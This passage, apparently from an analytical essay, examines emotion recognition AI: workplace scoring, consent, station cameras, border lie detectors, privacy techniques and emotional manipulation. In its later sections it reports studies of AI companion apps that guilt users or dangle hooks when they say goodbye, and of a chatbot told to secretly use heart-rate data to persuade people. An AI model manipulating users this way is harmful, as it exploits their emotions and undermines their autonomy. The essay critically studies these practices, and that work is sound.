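*Kick robots away with heart and head* reports a laboratory experiment and a scenario experiment in which AI interviews made employers less attractive to job seekers, partly by causing negative emotions and reducing trust. An applicant who feels worse because the interview is automated has more negative emotion to hide while trying to sound enthusiastic, but the experiments did not test whether applicants hid it.

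But some research has found that candidates generally misrepresent themselves less in recorded interviews than in live ones, perhaps because they have no interviewer to react to. We therefore can't assume that replacing an interviewer with software always leads to more acting.

### What software adds to an old practice

Hochschild described emotional labour, such as smiling because an employer requires it, decades before anyone sold emotion AI to call centres. Managers have long written scripts, listened in on calls and sent mystery shoppers, and customers complain about staff who seem surly. A sceptic could reasonably say that software only enforces rules that workers already had to follow.

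As the objection says, in most of the workplace examples the employer had decided that staff should sound warm before it bought the software. But software can change how strictly the employer enforces that rule. Suppose an agent takes 800 calls a month and lets her cheerful tone slip in 5% of them. If her supervisor listens to four calls a month, the chance of hearing at least one lapse is about 19%. Software that analyses every call and detects only half of the lapses would flag 20 of them, and these would appear on her record.

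Software also makes the standard more uniform. One supervisor may dislike a dry sense of humour that another enjoys, and an agent can move to the team where hers is welcome. But if fifty companies buy the same product, she may face the same standard in every job she applies for. A supervisor can also hear that a caller's husband has just died and understand why the agent does not sound upbeat. Software might miss this, especially if it analyses only the agent's tone.

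Applying a uniform standard has advantages too. A supervisor who hears insolence in every Black employee's voice also enforces a norm, and workers can find this bias very hard to prove. Software that applied a fair standard to everyone would be better, but tests of bias in existing systems give little reason to expect this by default.

None of the studies of workers separates the effect of the software from the effect of a demanding manager. The main reason to think software adds to the effect is that it can monitor much more than a manager can. That is a good reason to expect a larger effect, but not a measurement of one.

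### Whether the range of expression narrows

Suppose 40 of the broadband company's 100 agents are friendly in a dry, level voice. Every three months, the software rates 70% of the remaining dry agents as unfriendly, and a quarter of those switch permanently to a brighter voice. After a year, about 19 dry agents are left. If the vendor then retrains the software on the company's calls, the training data will include fewer than half as many dry voices, and the new version may be even worse at recognising them as friendly.

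The numbers are invented, and each assumption could fail. Agents might go back to their old voices once they know how low a score they can get away with. The vendor could deliberately keep plenty of dry voices in its training data. The company's calls could also come to sound more alike without any agent changing how they speak, if the company replaced its dry agents with brighter ones.

There is little sign so far that speech from people being scored is feeding back into the main research datasets. The speakers in those datasets are mostly actors and podcast guests, and no employer was scoring them for cheerfulness. A vendor that trains on its clients' recordings could create this feedback loop privately, and outsiders would have trouble detecting it.

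People also speak differently in different places. A waiter who is charming at work can be silent at home. The strong claim requires the approved expressions to spread beyond work, which none of the worker studies measured. The healthcare aide and the teacher said that monitoring affected what they felt, which makes lasting change more plausible, but they were describing their feelings at work.

The weak claim is therefore much better supported than the strong one. Some systems explicitly tell workers how to sound, and at least a few workers have obeyed. The idea that people in general are losing ways of expressing emotion is still a conjecture. Such a loss would also be hard to notice, because it could happen gradually and nobody would have recorded how common an expression used to be.

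### How to test it

A long-term study could follow several thousand workers at call centres that plan to introduce scoring. Researchers would record their voices for some months beforehand, then randomly assign each centre to one of four conditions: no scores, scores that only the worker sees, scores that affect pay, or closer monitoring by human supervisors. Comparing the last two would show how the effects of scoring tied to pay differ from those of closer human supervision.

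The researchers would need to measure how much people differ from one another as well as how cheerful they sound on average. They should use human listeners from several communities, because the vendor's own software might miss the expressions that were disappearing. They would also have to follow people who left, to distinguish workers who changed from those the company replaced.

Volunteers would also record conversations with friends and family, before the scoring began and for a few years afterwards, to test the strong claim. If their voices became more alike at work but not at home, scoring would have made only the job's norms for expressing emotion stricter. If their voices also became more alike at home, and stayed that way after the workers changed jobs, that would be the first good evidence for the strong claim. Being recorded might make people self-conscious, but it would do so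 in all four groups, so the researchers could still compare them.

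## Whether consent and data protection can limit surveillance

Volunteers in a study like that would know what the researchers were recording and could drop out. The woman who rang the broadband company about her bill knew at most that the company might record her call. Nobody told her that software would score her anger. Companies usually defend their use of personal data by saying customers agreed to it, or by promising to limit who sees the data and why. Both safeguards are weaker when the company creates the data itself by inferring how someone feels.

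### What is new about inferred emotion

People can't easily use their rights to delete and correct personal data when a company infers their emotions. A customer who doesn't know that software has scored her "anger 0.8" can't ask anyone to delete the score. If she does find out, she will struggle to correct it. She could use a utility bill to show that an address is wrong, but she has only her own word that she wasn't angry.

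The company can also create the score years after the call. Suppose it has kept two million recordings since 2019 for staff training. It could run new software on all of them over a weekend, and would then have emotion scores even for people who left for another provider long ago. Budapest Bank ran such software on recorded customer calls until Hungary's data protection authority intervened.

Gelman, Hastings and colleagues (2026), in *Workplace Surveillance and Insider Threat Risk Management*, point out that a customer who is told that a support line may record her can refuse. But the notice is often an automated message, which can't register a refusal. Even if she agrees to be recorded, she has not agreed to an analysis of her mood. That is a second purpose, and Mohammad tells developers to get permission before they use data for one.

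Emotion scores can also suggest facts more private than a person's mood, such as their health or politics. One angry call means little, but if a customer's voice grows slower and flatter over a year of calls, she might have depression or Parkinson's disease. Her expressions during a minister's speech might suggest how she votes. These guesses may well be wrong, but a lender who believes one could still refuse her a loan.

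Mohammad adopts the privacy expert Ann Cavoukian's view that privacy is about choice, not secrecy. This view fits emotion better than one based on secrecy. A man who shouts at his phone in the street is not hiding his anger from the people around him, but he has not chosen to let a shop store a record of it and use it later.

### Profiles of groups

Data protection law mostly covers people who can be identified, so it may not apply to cameras that detect moods without recording whose they are. Vendors may say their cameras work this way, using "soft biometrics" such as age range, gender and mood to sort people without identifying them. LSE Business Review's *Tech firms want to detect your emotions* (2017) asked what should happen if a shop's camera detected a shopper's emotion but not her identity. Some Chinese malls have since used emotion recognition on hundreds or even thousands of people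 a day, according to Shazeda Ahmed in the AI Now Institute's *Smile for the camera*.

Mohammad answers with the idea of group privacy, from the philosopher Luciano Floridi. Floridi compared most people to sardines. Each sardine may think the net is meant for it, but the fishermen want the whole shoal, so saving the sardine requires protecting the shoal.

Suppose cameras in the broadband company's shops classify 30% of customers in one town as frustrated, compared with 15% in another. Managers expect trouble in the first town and stop offering payment plans there. The company has stored no names or faces, yet a resident who has never entered the shop can no longer spread her bill over six months.

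Individual consent would hardly help her. If 200 of 1,000 customers refused to let the cameras analyse them, and their moods were much like everyone else's, the company would still have its profile of the town. The margin of error on the 30% estimate would grow only from about 2.8 percentage points to 3.2.

Anonymous records can also become personal again. If a camera logs "frustrated, female, 35 to 44" at 14:32, and the till logs a loyalty card at 14:33, the company can probably work out who she was.

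### Cameras at railway stations

In 2022 Network Rail, the state-owned company that runs most of Britain's railway infrastructure, began testing AI cameras at major stations. The trials covered eight stations, including London Euston, London Waterloo and Manchester Piccadilly, according to *UK train stations trialled Amazon emotion detection that could feed you adverts* (2024) by the civil liberties group Big Brother Watch. The group obtained Network Rail's documents through a freedom of information request. By April 2023 each station had five to seven AI cameras or sensors, TechSpot reported.

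Most of the work was about trespassing, overcrowding, bicycle theft and slippery floors. But some cameras photographed passengers at the ticket barriers and sent the images to Amazon's Rekognition software, which estimated their gender and age range. In *Network Rail denies using AI cameras to detect passengers’ emotions*, Lancefield (2024) reported that the documents described a system that could assess whether someone was happy, sad or angry. Network Rail had written that it could use this to "measure satisfaction" and "maximise advertising and retail revenue".

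Big Brother Watch says some stations analysed passengers' emotions. Network Rail says none did, and its contractor, Purple Transform, says it ruled out emotion detection during the trials and stored no images, according to Xataka On's *Officials Used AI Cameras to 'Read' Emotions on UK Subways*. Network Rail accepts that the software recorded demographic details, and says that part of the programme has ended. Big Brother Watch complained to the Information Commissioner, Britain's data protection regulator.

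The documents are good evidence of what Network Rail considered doing, but not that it went ahead. Passengers could not have checked, because Rekognition can return emotion labels together with its estimates of age and gender, and a camera looks the same whether its images are used to estimate only age and gender or emotions as well. Anyone who objected could have avoided the barriers only by not taking the train.

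### Suspects, prisoners and protesters

In 2021 the BBC reported that Chinese police had tested emotion recognition on Uyghurs, a mostly Muslim minority in Xinjiang. Its source, a software engineer who feared for his safety, would not let the BBC name him or his company. He said he had installed the cameras in police stations, three metres from the subject, according to RNZ's *AI emotion-detection software tested on Uyghurs*. He also showed reporters photographs of five detainees on whom he said police had used the system. The Independent's *China tests AI ‘emotion-detection’ software on Uighur Muslims* reports that the Chinese embassy in London told the BBC that the rights of all ethnic groups were guaranteed, which does not address the engineer's claim.

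One anonymous witness and five photographs can't show how widely police used the system or what happened to the people it flagged. The report is still plausible, because there is other evidence of similar products. According to The Star's *China growing use of emotion recognition tech raises rights concerns* (2021), ARTICLE 19's study of the Chinese market identified dozens of companies selling such tools, including cameras that help police monitor suspects' faces during interrogations. A December 2025 report by the Australian Strategic Policy Institute, covered by ABC17 News, described a Chinese prison whose cameras monitored inmates' expressions and flagged those who seemed angry.

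A critic quoted in Towson University's *AI emotion-detection software tested on Uyghurs* (2021) objected that the software treated understandable nervousness under enormous pressure "as an indication of guilt". People in custody have good reason to be frightened, so even software that detected fear perfectly would give police no grounds for thinking that a frightened detainee had done anything wrong.

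Reading a suspect's face can also get around the right to stay silent. Courts often distinguish testimony, which police may not compel, from physical evidence such as fingerprints, which they may. Emotion recognition blurs this line because it measures the face to find out what is in the suspect's mind. The US Supreme Court remarked in *Schmerber v. California* (1966) that lie detector tests may draw out responses that are essentially testimony. Suspects know when they are strapped to a traditional lie detector, but software can analyse an ordinary interview video without their knowledge.

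Mohammad warns that governments can combine emotion recognition with stance detection, which infers whether someone supports or opposes a policy, for mass surveillance. Many people go to demonstrations because they are angry, so a camera that flags angry faces there mostly flags people exercising their right to protest. The software can't distinguish anger about a new law from an intention to throw a bottle. People who expect police to score their faces may also stay at home, whether or not the software works.

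### A lie detector at the border

iBorderCtrl was a research project on faster border checks, which the European Union funded with about €4.5 million and which ended in August 2019. One part of it was a lie detector. A traveller sat in front of a webcam before her journey and answered questions from an animated border guard. Software measured 38 features in each second of video, such as blinking, head movements and reddening of the face, and a neural network turned them into a judgement about whether she was lying. At the border, a real guard scanned a code and saw her score.

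Its developers reported an accuracy of about 75%. *The politics of deceptive borders* (2019), a critical study of the project, explains how they got this figure. They had 32 people play truthful or deceptive travellers. The deceptive ones learned a false identity and packed items such as soap powder that stood in for drugs. The developers trained the network on 30 of the participants and tested it on the other two, one truthful and one deceptive. They did this nine times with different test pairs.

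Accuracy averaged 76% for the truthful people, ranging from 38% to 100%, and 74% for the deceptive ones, ranging from 10% to 100%. With only nine people in each group, the averages are too uncertain to support screening real travellers, who also have more at stake than the participants did with a bag of soap powder.

The study then assumes that the averages are accurate and that 50 of every 1,000 travellers lie. The system would catch about 37 of the liars and miss 13. It would also flag about 232 of the 950 honest travellers, or nearly one in four. Only about 14% of the people it flagged would be lying.

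*We Tested Europe's New Lie Detector for Travelers* (2019) describes how a reporter for *The Intercept* tried a lie detector for travellers before crossing from Serbia into Hungary. She answered all 16 questions truthfully, but the system judged four answers false and gave her a score of 48 out of 100. A Hungarian officer said the result suggested further checks, though nobody carried them out. She saw her result only because *The Intercept* made a formal request for her data.

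Official accounts of the trials are hard to reconcile with hers. In *Parliamentary question*, Johansson (2020) replied for the European Commission that the tests had involved only project staff and that the project had never envisaged piloting a working system. Yet the project's own summary, CORDIS's *Periodic Reporting for period 2*, describes "extensive piloting tests" in three countries, with border guards taking part. It describes some results as promising but gives no error rates.

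Patrick Breyer, then a member of the European Parliament, sued to see documents from the iBorderCtrl project. According to his *iBorderCtrl*, the Commission conceded that the project had never evaluated how many people the system classified as liars, how often it was wrong, or whether it was wrong more often about some groups. EU courts granted him partial access in 2021 and rejected full access in 2023. They let the project withhold documents about its specific technology, including its treatment of false positives and discrimination, to protect the companies' commercial interests. Breyer is a campaigner describing his own case, but if he is right, outsiders could not check the risks of a publicly funded lie detector.

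### Tools and patents at work

Employers have more regular access to people's faces and voices than border guards do. The Irish Times' *Workplace mood monitoring tech may not be something to smile about* (2026) reports that Microsoft recently filed for a patent on recording expressions and body language in meetings, and that Amazon and Nvidia filed for patents on inferring emotions from sound. Meta has patented a wearable device that analyses its wearer's emotions from their voice and surroundings. Companies never commercialise most patents, so these filings show that the companies are interested in the technology, not that they have installed it. Boyd and Andalibi (2023), in *Automated Emotion Recognition in the Workplace*, studied such patents and warned that the technology's failures could go unnoticed and still influence important decisions about workers.

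Other tools are already on sale. Imentiv AI, a Californian start-up, offers to analyse job candidates' faces and voices. A federation of labour unions told the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection that call centres for the insurers MetLife and Humana had used software that checked agents' tone and sent supervisors a list of the agents it corrected most. The federation was sponsoring the state's bill against such tools, so it had a reason to pick alarming examples. MorphCast, another vendor, moved its headquarters from Florence to the San Francisco Bay Area after the EU banned most emotion AI at work, according to The Decoder's *Pseudoscientific emotion AI is invading the workplace, an Atlantic report shows*.

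An executive at the office rental company WeWork once suggested using cameras and listening devices to track people's moods in its buildings, but the idea came to nothing. According to the Irish Times, a prototype gave high scores for an uncomfortable smile.

### Consent when refusal is costly

A traveller can agree to a lie detector test and still get a worse result because of her skin colour. The iBorderCtrl project accepted on its website that its lie detector would affect travellers' fundamental rights, but mistakenly argued that because the test was voluntary, problems of discrimination and human dignity "therefore cannot occur". Consent to a trial also does not extend to a later version that everyone has to pass.

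Consent is worth most when people know what they are agreeing to, can refuse without losing much, and can change their minds. A traveller who refuses an optional test may reasonably expect a longer interview. If she has a connection to catch or a visa at risk, she will probably take the test.

At work, refusing emotion scoring can itself be revealing. Suppose the broadband company makes scoring optional and 90 of its 100 agents agree. Their supervisor can't see scores for the other ten, but he knows who refused. If he suspects that they have something to hide, some of them will sign up next year to avoid suspicion, even though the company hasn't forced them to, and the few who still refuse will stand out even more.

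Consent is also hard to apply in schools because a camera films everyone in the room. If one family in a class of thirty refuses, the school will probably move their child, though it could instead switch off the camera or rely on software to ignore her. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), an American campaign group, argues that emotion recognition discourages students and employees from expressing themselves freely and lets people in power micromanage them.

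Jeffrey Stanton, who studies workplace monitoring, told The Irish Times that remote work during the pandemic had accustomed people to being watched and so brought them closer to accepting emotion tracking. He also thinks cameras could be useful if employers involved workers in the decision and never used the results for negative feedback. Workers would have to trust their employer to keep to the second condition even when business was poor.

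Workers have a better chance of refusing monitoring together than one at a time. Meta says it scaled back a plan to record employees' keystrokes and mouse movements after staff complained in 2026. The plan did not involve emotion recognition, but the employees achieved what no individual opt-out could. Employers can also use monitoring to counter collective pressure. The Californian unions say that Perceptyx, a company that analyses staff surveys and other information, has claimed it could build a "union vulnerability index" of the groups most likely to organise.

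### What people say they accept

Whether people accept emotion detection depends a good deal on whether the data identifies them. In a survey of about 2,000 British adults that Andrew McStay described in LSE Business Review, roughly half rejected every form of emotion detection, while just under a third accepted it if it did not identify them. Younger people were more open to the technology, but only 13.8% of those aged 18 to 24 accepted having emotional data linked to their identity. The survey is about a decade old, so it can't show what young adults think now.

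Americans are especially wary of emotion recognition at work. InternetUA's *На роботі можуть стежити за кожною вашою реакцією* (2026) cites a Pew finding that about 70% of respondents oppose it there. The article gives no date for the finding, but the figure matches a December 2022 Pew survey that asked American adults about employers analysing workers' facial expressions. If that is the source, it predates most people's first use of a chatbot, and opinion may have shifted either way since.

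The two surveys used different questions in different countries, so the gap between half and 70% doesn't prove that people mind more at work than in a shop, though it would fit with their having more to lose at work. Neither result supports treating silence as consent, since many people would refuse if asked.

### What technical protection can do

Engineers have tried to make emotion recognition, and the services that might be used for it, reveal less. The simplest method is to run the model on the phone or headset itself, so that the recording never reaches the company's servers. Hackers then can't steal a central archive of voices, and the company can't reanalyse old calls with new software. But a headset could erase the recording and still send "anger 0.8" to a supervisor who only wants the score. On-device processing keeps the worker's emotions private only if the score also stays with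 her.

A second method removes emotional cues from speech before it leaves the device. In *Emotionless* (2019), Ranya Aloufi, Hamed Haddadi and David Boyle built a filter that sits between a speaker and a cloud service such as a voice assistant. It makes expressive speech sound neutral and is designed to keep the words intelligible. In their tests, it reduced the identification of speakers' emotions by about 96%.

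That result covers only emotion in the sound of the voice. A customer who says "I'm furious" through the filter still reveals anger in the words, which today's general-purpose models mainly rely on. A determined company could also train a new classifier on filtered speech to look for cues that the filter had left behind. The filter would also prevent a nurse on the other end of the line from hearing that a patient was frightened.

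Much work on voice privacy aims to hide speakers' identities rather than their emotions. The organisers of the 2024 VoicePrivacy Challenge, a competition for researchers, asked entrants to conceal who was speaking while preserving both the words and the emotion, which many applications need. This processing would protect a caller's identity, but her mood could still be used in a profile of her town.

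The third method, federated training, lets a developer train a model without collecting the recordings. The developer sends a copy of the model to many phones. Each phone adjusts its copy using its owner's speech and returns the adjusted model, and a server averages the results:

new model = the sum, over all phones, of (n for that phone ÷ N) × w for that phone

Here w is the set of numbers that make up the phone's adjusted model, n is how many clips the phone used, and N is the total number of clips used by all phones. The process repeats until the model stops improving.

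The numbers each device sends back still contain information about the speech that produced them. In *Attribute Inference Attack of Speech Emotion Recognition in Federated Learning Settings* (2021), Tiantian Feng and colleagues used these numbers to predict participants' gender in three datasets of acted speech, though the model was being trained only to recognize emotion. Most of the leaked information seemed to come from the model's first layer.

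Developers can add random noise to each update so that it depends less on any one person's data, an approach called differential privacy. In a 2022 follow-up study, Feng and colleagues found that noise worked well against an attacker who saw a single update, but less well against one who saw several. Mohammad also cautions that such techniques vary in effectiveness. More fundamentally, federated training protects only the people who help to train the model, and an employer can use the finished model on anyone.

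### When the deployer is the threat

Methods such as on-device processing and encryption work best when the speaker and the company that runs the system both want to keep outsiders away from the data. A patient who tracks her mood on her own phone gains a lot from on-device processing because she fears hackers and advertisers. A call-centre agent mainly fears her supervisor, and encrypting the score in transit does not protect her from him because he is its intended recipient.

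The employer can also remove a safeguard it chose to add. Gelman and colleagues describe how Barclays introduced software that gave managers anonymised figures on how long staff worked at their desks, and later extended it to track individuals. In Amazon's French warehouses, managers used handheld scanners, which were not designed for surveillance, to measure how fast employees worked, and the French data protection authority fined the company €32 million. Neither system inferred emotion, but a company could change an emotion recognition system in the same way with a software update.

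Protection against a company that deploys emotion recognition has to be under someone else's control. A caller can, at least in principle, run a voice filter on her own phone, but a call-centre agent who has to use the company's headset can't. The agent would need a union, a regulator or some other outsider with the right to inspect the software, see what it sends and check it again after each update. It would be simpler to send her voice to the customer without analysing it.

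## Whether inferred emotion gives power to manipulate

A headset that sends an agent's or a caller's score to a supervisor could also send it to the sales system. If the broadband company's software detects anger in the first minute of a call, the company can change what the caller hears next. It might put her through to someone who can refund her. It might also hold back an offer until she sounds relieved, because it expects relieved people to agree to more.

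### Persuasion, tact and manipulation

Manipulation means getting someone to do something by exploiting a feeling or weakness that has no real bearing on whether they should do it. This is narrower than affecting someone's feelings, which people do all the time, including with kind words. Persuasion gives people reasons they can weigh for themselves, and tact adapts the manner of speaking to the listener's mood without interfering with their choice.

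A customer service agent who drops the cheerful script because software scores a caller's anger at 0.8 is being tactful. If he tells her that a newer router would stop the dropouts she has complained about, and what it costs, he is persuading her. If he waits for the software to detect relief about her refund and then offers a two-year television contract, he is probably manipulating her, because her relief has no bearing on whether she wants more television.

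An appeal to emotion is not necessarily manipulative. If a charity makes donors sad about a famine, and the famine is as bad as the appeal suggests, the sadness helps them see why the money matters.

Mohammad says there is a fine line between managing emotions and manipulating them. If a designer removed the anger signal to prevent manipulation, the system could no longer use it to respond tactfully.

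### Three steps, each of which can fail

To manipulate people through inferred emotion, a company has to:

1. detect a person's state;
2. know what works on people in that state;
3. act on this without the person being aware of it.

Detection of felt emotion is weak, as El-Tawil and colleagues found with recorded monologues, and this reduces the effect of any manipulation that relies on it. Suppose 2,000 of 10,000 callers are relieved, and that 6% of relieved callers accept an offer, compared with 4% of the others. The software correctly flags 60% of the relieved callers and wrongly flags 20% of the rest, 2,800 people in all. About 136 of them accept, compared with about 123 if the company had picked 2,800 callers at random, a gain of 13 sales.

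Thirteen extra sales are too few to alarm anyone, but at the same rate a company with ten million calls would gain about 13,000 at almost no extra cost, and no caller would notice anything odd.

A company can also track which offers sell best after certain patterns of speech or clicks, and keep using those offers, without inferring anyone's emotions. Flaws in the science of emotion recognition therefore protect people from manipulation less than they might seem to.

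### Facebook's experiment on the news feed

In January 2012 Facebook altered the news feeds of 689,003 users for a week. Kramer, Guillory and Hancock (2014) reported the results in *Experimental evidence of massive-scale emotional contagion through social networks*. Facebook's software hid a share of friends' posts that contained positive words from some users, and a share of those with negative words from others. Control groups lost a similar number of posts at random. The researchers then counted the emotional words in users' own posts.

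Users who saw fewer positive posts used fewer positive words, by 0.1 percentage points, or one word in a thousand, and more negative words, by 0.04 points. Hiding negative posts had the opposite effects, of about the same size. The largest standardised effect was d = 0.02, a difference between averages of a fiftieth of a standard deviation. If word use followed a bell curve, about 50.8% of the users who saw fewer positive posts would fall below the control group's average, instead of 50%.

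Facebook's experiment is good evidence that a platform can shift what people write, and that the average shift is tiny. It is weaker evidence about feelings, since people may match the tone of their friends' posts without sharing the mood. Facebook also didn't pick users by their emotional state or try to sell them anything, so the experiment didn't test emotional targeting.

The users did not know about the study. Facebook relied on the data policy they had accepted when they joined. Verma, the editor of the journal that published the results, later issued an expression of concern that the data collection may not have been fully consistent with obtaining informed consent and letting participants opt out.

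### The leaked document on teenagers' moods

In 2017 *The Australian* obtained a 23-page Facebook document about young users. According to BuzzFeed News' *Facebook Created A Report That Described How Advertisers Could Target Insecure Teenagers*, the document said Facebook could work out from posts and contacts when people as young as 14 felt "worthless", "insecure" or "stressed", and described how advertisers could reach them when they needed "a confidence boost". The Conversation reported that the analysis covered 6.4 million young people.

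In *Comments on Research and Ad Targeting* (2017), Facebook called the story misleading. It said that it offered no tools for targeting people by emotional state, that it had never used the analysis to target ads, and that the data were anonymous and aggregated. It admitted that the research had bypassed its review process.

The dispute came back in 2025, when Sarah Wynn-Williams, a former policy director at Facebook, testified to the US Senate. In written answers afterwards, *Questions for the Record for Sarah Wynn-Williams* (2025), she said that emotional targeting had been widespread throughout her time there and that the company had sold advertisers access to teenagers in fragile states. In one of her examples, a girl deletes a selfie and then sees ads for beauty products and weight-loss supplements. Senator Charles Grassley (2025) repeated this example in a letter to Meta, Facebook's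 parent company. Meta called her testimony "divorced from reality and riddled with false claims", according to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre, and pointed to its 2017 statement.

Grassley's letter quotes internal messages about how to answer *The Australian*. Joel Kaplan, then a vice president, asked whether the company really couldn't confirm that it did not target people by insecurity or by how they felt. Its deputy chief privacy officer replied, "That's correct, unfortunately." The messages are awkward for Meta because its public statement sounded so sure. They show that senior staff could not rule out the practice, but not that it happened.

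Senator Grassley's office, in *Grassley, Blackburn, Hawley Demand Answers on Meta’s Emotional Targeting of Children* (2025), added a draft presentation of a 2014 Facebook study of 1,000 people aged 13 to 24 and the emotional triggers that lead them to share content from brands. The senators think this contradicts the 2017 statement. The presentation seems to show an interest in using young people's emotions for marketing, but a study of 1,000 people is not a tool for identifying when a particular teenager is sad. In reply to the first letter, Meta had sent research that was already public and pointed to its policy on requests for new targeting segments, updated after the 2017 story. Grassley (2026) wrote in July that Meta had still not answered in full.

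Even if every allegation is true, nobody outside the company knows whether the ads sold more to a girl when she felt insecure than on an ordinary day. Parents might reasonably object to the attempt whether or not it worked.

### Messages fitted to the person

Researchers have studied tailoring messages to lasting traits more than to passing moods, and *Sensed but Not Told* (Wei, Qu and colleagues, 2026) summarises their conflicting results. Messages that match the reader's personality or values can be more persuasive than generic ones, and GPT-4 has beaten human debaters when given basic facts about its opponent. But other large studies found that tailoring added little to a strong message written for everyone. In two experiments on charitable giving, varying a chatbot's emotional language or personality changed how much people trusted or empathised with it, but did not consistently change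 donations.

A message tailored to the listener's inferred emotion should be compared with a generic one. If the best generic argument already accounts for most of the persuasion, a seller gains little from knowing the listener, and the remaining concern is the skill of the argument. *Large Language Models Persuade Without Planning Theory of Mind (2026)* also suggests that knowing the listener adds little, since, as its title states, the models persuaded without planning around the other person's state of mind.

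Many experiments on manipulation do not vary the information the system has about the user. In *When LLMs Manipulate* (2026), for instance, 120 people received chatbot replies that used tactics such as fear, scarcity or time pressure, in an order fixed beforehand regardless of their moods.

### A chatbot that receives the user's heart rate

Wei and colleagues compared a chatbot that receives signals from the user's body with one that does not. Twenty-four people wore a virtual-reality headset with built-in sensors for heart rate and pupil size. Each had four spoken conversations of six to eight minutes with GPT-4 Turbo, which argued against an opinion they held on a subject such as education or social media. In two conversations, the model received figures on how much the person's heart rate and pupil size had varied during each turn. Its instructions were to infer the person's state, choose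 a suitable tone and not mention the signals. Participants learned about the sensing only after their second conversation.

While the sensing was secret, participants rated the chatbot's persuasiveness at 3.75 out of 7 with the signals and 2.33 without. Over all four conversations, opinions moved towards the chatbot's side in 25 of 47 cases with the signals and 12 of 46 without.

That large difference doesn't show that the chatbot read anyone's emotions correctly. The version with signals also had extra instructions that changed its style. About 68% of its replies contained a question mark, compared with 92% for the other version, so people may have found it more convincing because it was more assertive. In an earlier check, judges saw emotional adaptation in 251 of 252 comparisons when the model had both the data and the instructions, but in only 38 when it had the instructions alone. The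 data therefore affected the replies, but may not have needed to be accurate. The researchers could test this by giving the model a stranger's heart rate. If the chatbot were just as persuasive, the sensors would be adding little more than an instruction to sound confident would.

The sample was also small, and each person argued about different topics in different conditions. The researchers measured opinions immediately afterwards, so a one-point change on a scale may not last until the next day.

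### Companion apps at the moment of goodbye

The strongest experimental evidence on emotional pressure from chatbots does not involve emotion recognition. De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025), in *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, studied apps that offer friendship or romance with an artificial character. In the conversations they examined, 12% to 23% of users said goodbye before leaving, and more did so after long chats. A goodbye is a sign that the app is about to lose the user's attention.

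The researchers had GPT-4o play the user in 200 short conversations on each of six companion apps. GPT-4o said goodbye after four exchanges, and two of the researchers classified the app's reply. They counted replies in which the companion tried to make the user feel guilty ("You're leaving already?"), hinted at something worth staying for, said it would suffer, or role-played physically restraining the user.

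| App | Replies to a goodbye that used emotional manipulation |
|---|---|
| PolyBuzz | 59% |
| Talkie | 57% |
| Replika | 31% |
| Character.ai | 26.5% |
| Chai | 13.5% |
| Flourish | 0% |

The average for the first five was 37.4%. Flourish, a wellness app run by a public benefit corporation, was the only one that sold no premium extras. One app can't prove that the business model makes the difference, but it shows that a companion app can let users leave.

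De Freitas and colleagues had 1,161 American adults chat with an AI companion called Jessie for 15 minutes and then send a farewell. Jessie answered with either a polite goodbye or one of five manipulative replies. All five manipulative replies kept people in the chat longer. After the polite goodbye, people sent an average of 0.23 further messages and left within about 16 seconds. After "before you go, I want to say one more thing", they sent 3.60 messages and stayed about 98 seconds. Replies that claimed neediness had a smaller effect, with an average of 0.93 messages.

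Curiosity and anger, rather than enjoyment, explained the extra engagement. In about three quarters of 250 conversations that continued after a manipulative reply, the person said again that they wanted to leave, and many people kept talking just to be polite.

The effect is real, but it amounts to about a minute and a half of a paid participant's time, and people naturally ask "What is it?" when promised more information. In a second experiment, with 1,160 people, the same hook worked as well after 5 minutes of chat as after 15, so it doesn't seem to depend on a bond. Nobody measured loneliness, spending or what happens after many goodbyes.

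In a further experiment, the cruder tactics of physical restraint and guilt about the companion's suffering made people more inclined to give up the app. The more effective curiosity hook did not, though people rated it as more manipulative than a plain goodbye. A company that tested replies by how long users stayed and whether they came back would probably settle on the hook, even if no one there intended to manipulate users.

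None of these studies carries out all three steps and then measures a purchase, a vote or another important decision. The Facebook researchers changed emotional content without knowing anyone's mood, and the companion apps exploited a moment that anyone could detect. Wei and colleagues came closest, but they studied 24 people and did not test the chatbot's accuracy. It is plausible that software can find someone's weak moment and use it to change what they do, but researchers have mostly not measured this.

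### The same signal used to help

Suppose a man who wants to stop smoking wears a watch that detects when he is tense, which is when he usually smokes. An app then suggests that he call his brother. A company that sells vapes could buy the same signal and send him a discount. Both messages would rely on detecting that he is tense and predicting that he is likely to smoke.

The most important difference is whose goal the message serves. The smoker chose to quit, and the app helps him do what he decided in a calmer moment. Profit doesn't settle the matter, because the quitting app may charge a subscription. A better test is how the app behaves when his interests conflict with its owner's, for example when he has stopped smoking and wants to cancel. With a companion app, that conflict arises every time the user says goodbye.

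He also knows that the first app reads his tension, and he can switch it off. Wei and colleagues mention several systems that people could use on similar terms, for stress, sleep and overuse of phones. But telling people about sensing may not protect them much. After participants learned about the sensing, the chatbot's advantage in rated persuasiveness fell from 1.42 points to 0.33, but how far it moved their opinions did not clearly fall. One participant knew that the chatbot was using the signals but couldn't tell how. Since disclosure always came halfway through, tiredness or practice could also explain the lower ratings. Wei and colleagues recommend a constant sign that shows when the system is using such data, a log for auditors, and an off switch that removes the instructions along with the signals.

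Understanding the technology may protect people more than a notice does. In *Train Yourself as an LLM* (2026), people who had role-played the training of a language model were harder to persuade afterwards, with an odds ratio of 0.58. At that ratio, if half of the people who hadn't done the role-play were persuaded, about 37% of those who had would be. The result was barely statistically significant.

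Vulnerability is harder to turn into a rule, because helpers and exploiters both want to reach people when they are vulnerable. A teenager who feels worthless at midnight may need a kind reply then more than at any other time, but she is also less able to judge an advertisement. That is a good reason to keep sellers from getting data about her emotions, even if she once agreed to share it.

Whether calming a distressed person is harmless depends on why she is distressed. The woman who rang the broadband company had already paid her bill, so she had good reason to be angry, and her anger kept her on the line until somebody fixed the problem. If a chatbot had soothed her into hanging up without a refund, her anger score would have fallen, and the company might have recorded the call as a success.

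## What the law forbids and allows

In the European Union, a broadband company may use software to score a caller's anger as long as it tells the caller, but it may not use the same software on the voice of the employee who answers. California's lawmakers have also chosen to protect employees, though their ban and Europe's each cover some software that the other does not.

### Three tiers in the EU's AI Act

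The AI Act, the EU's main law on artificial intelligence, treats emotion recognition in three ways.

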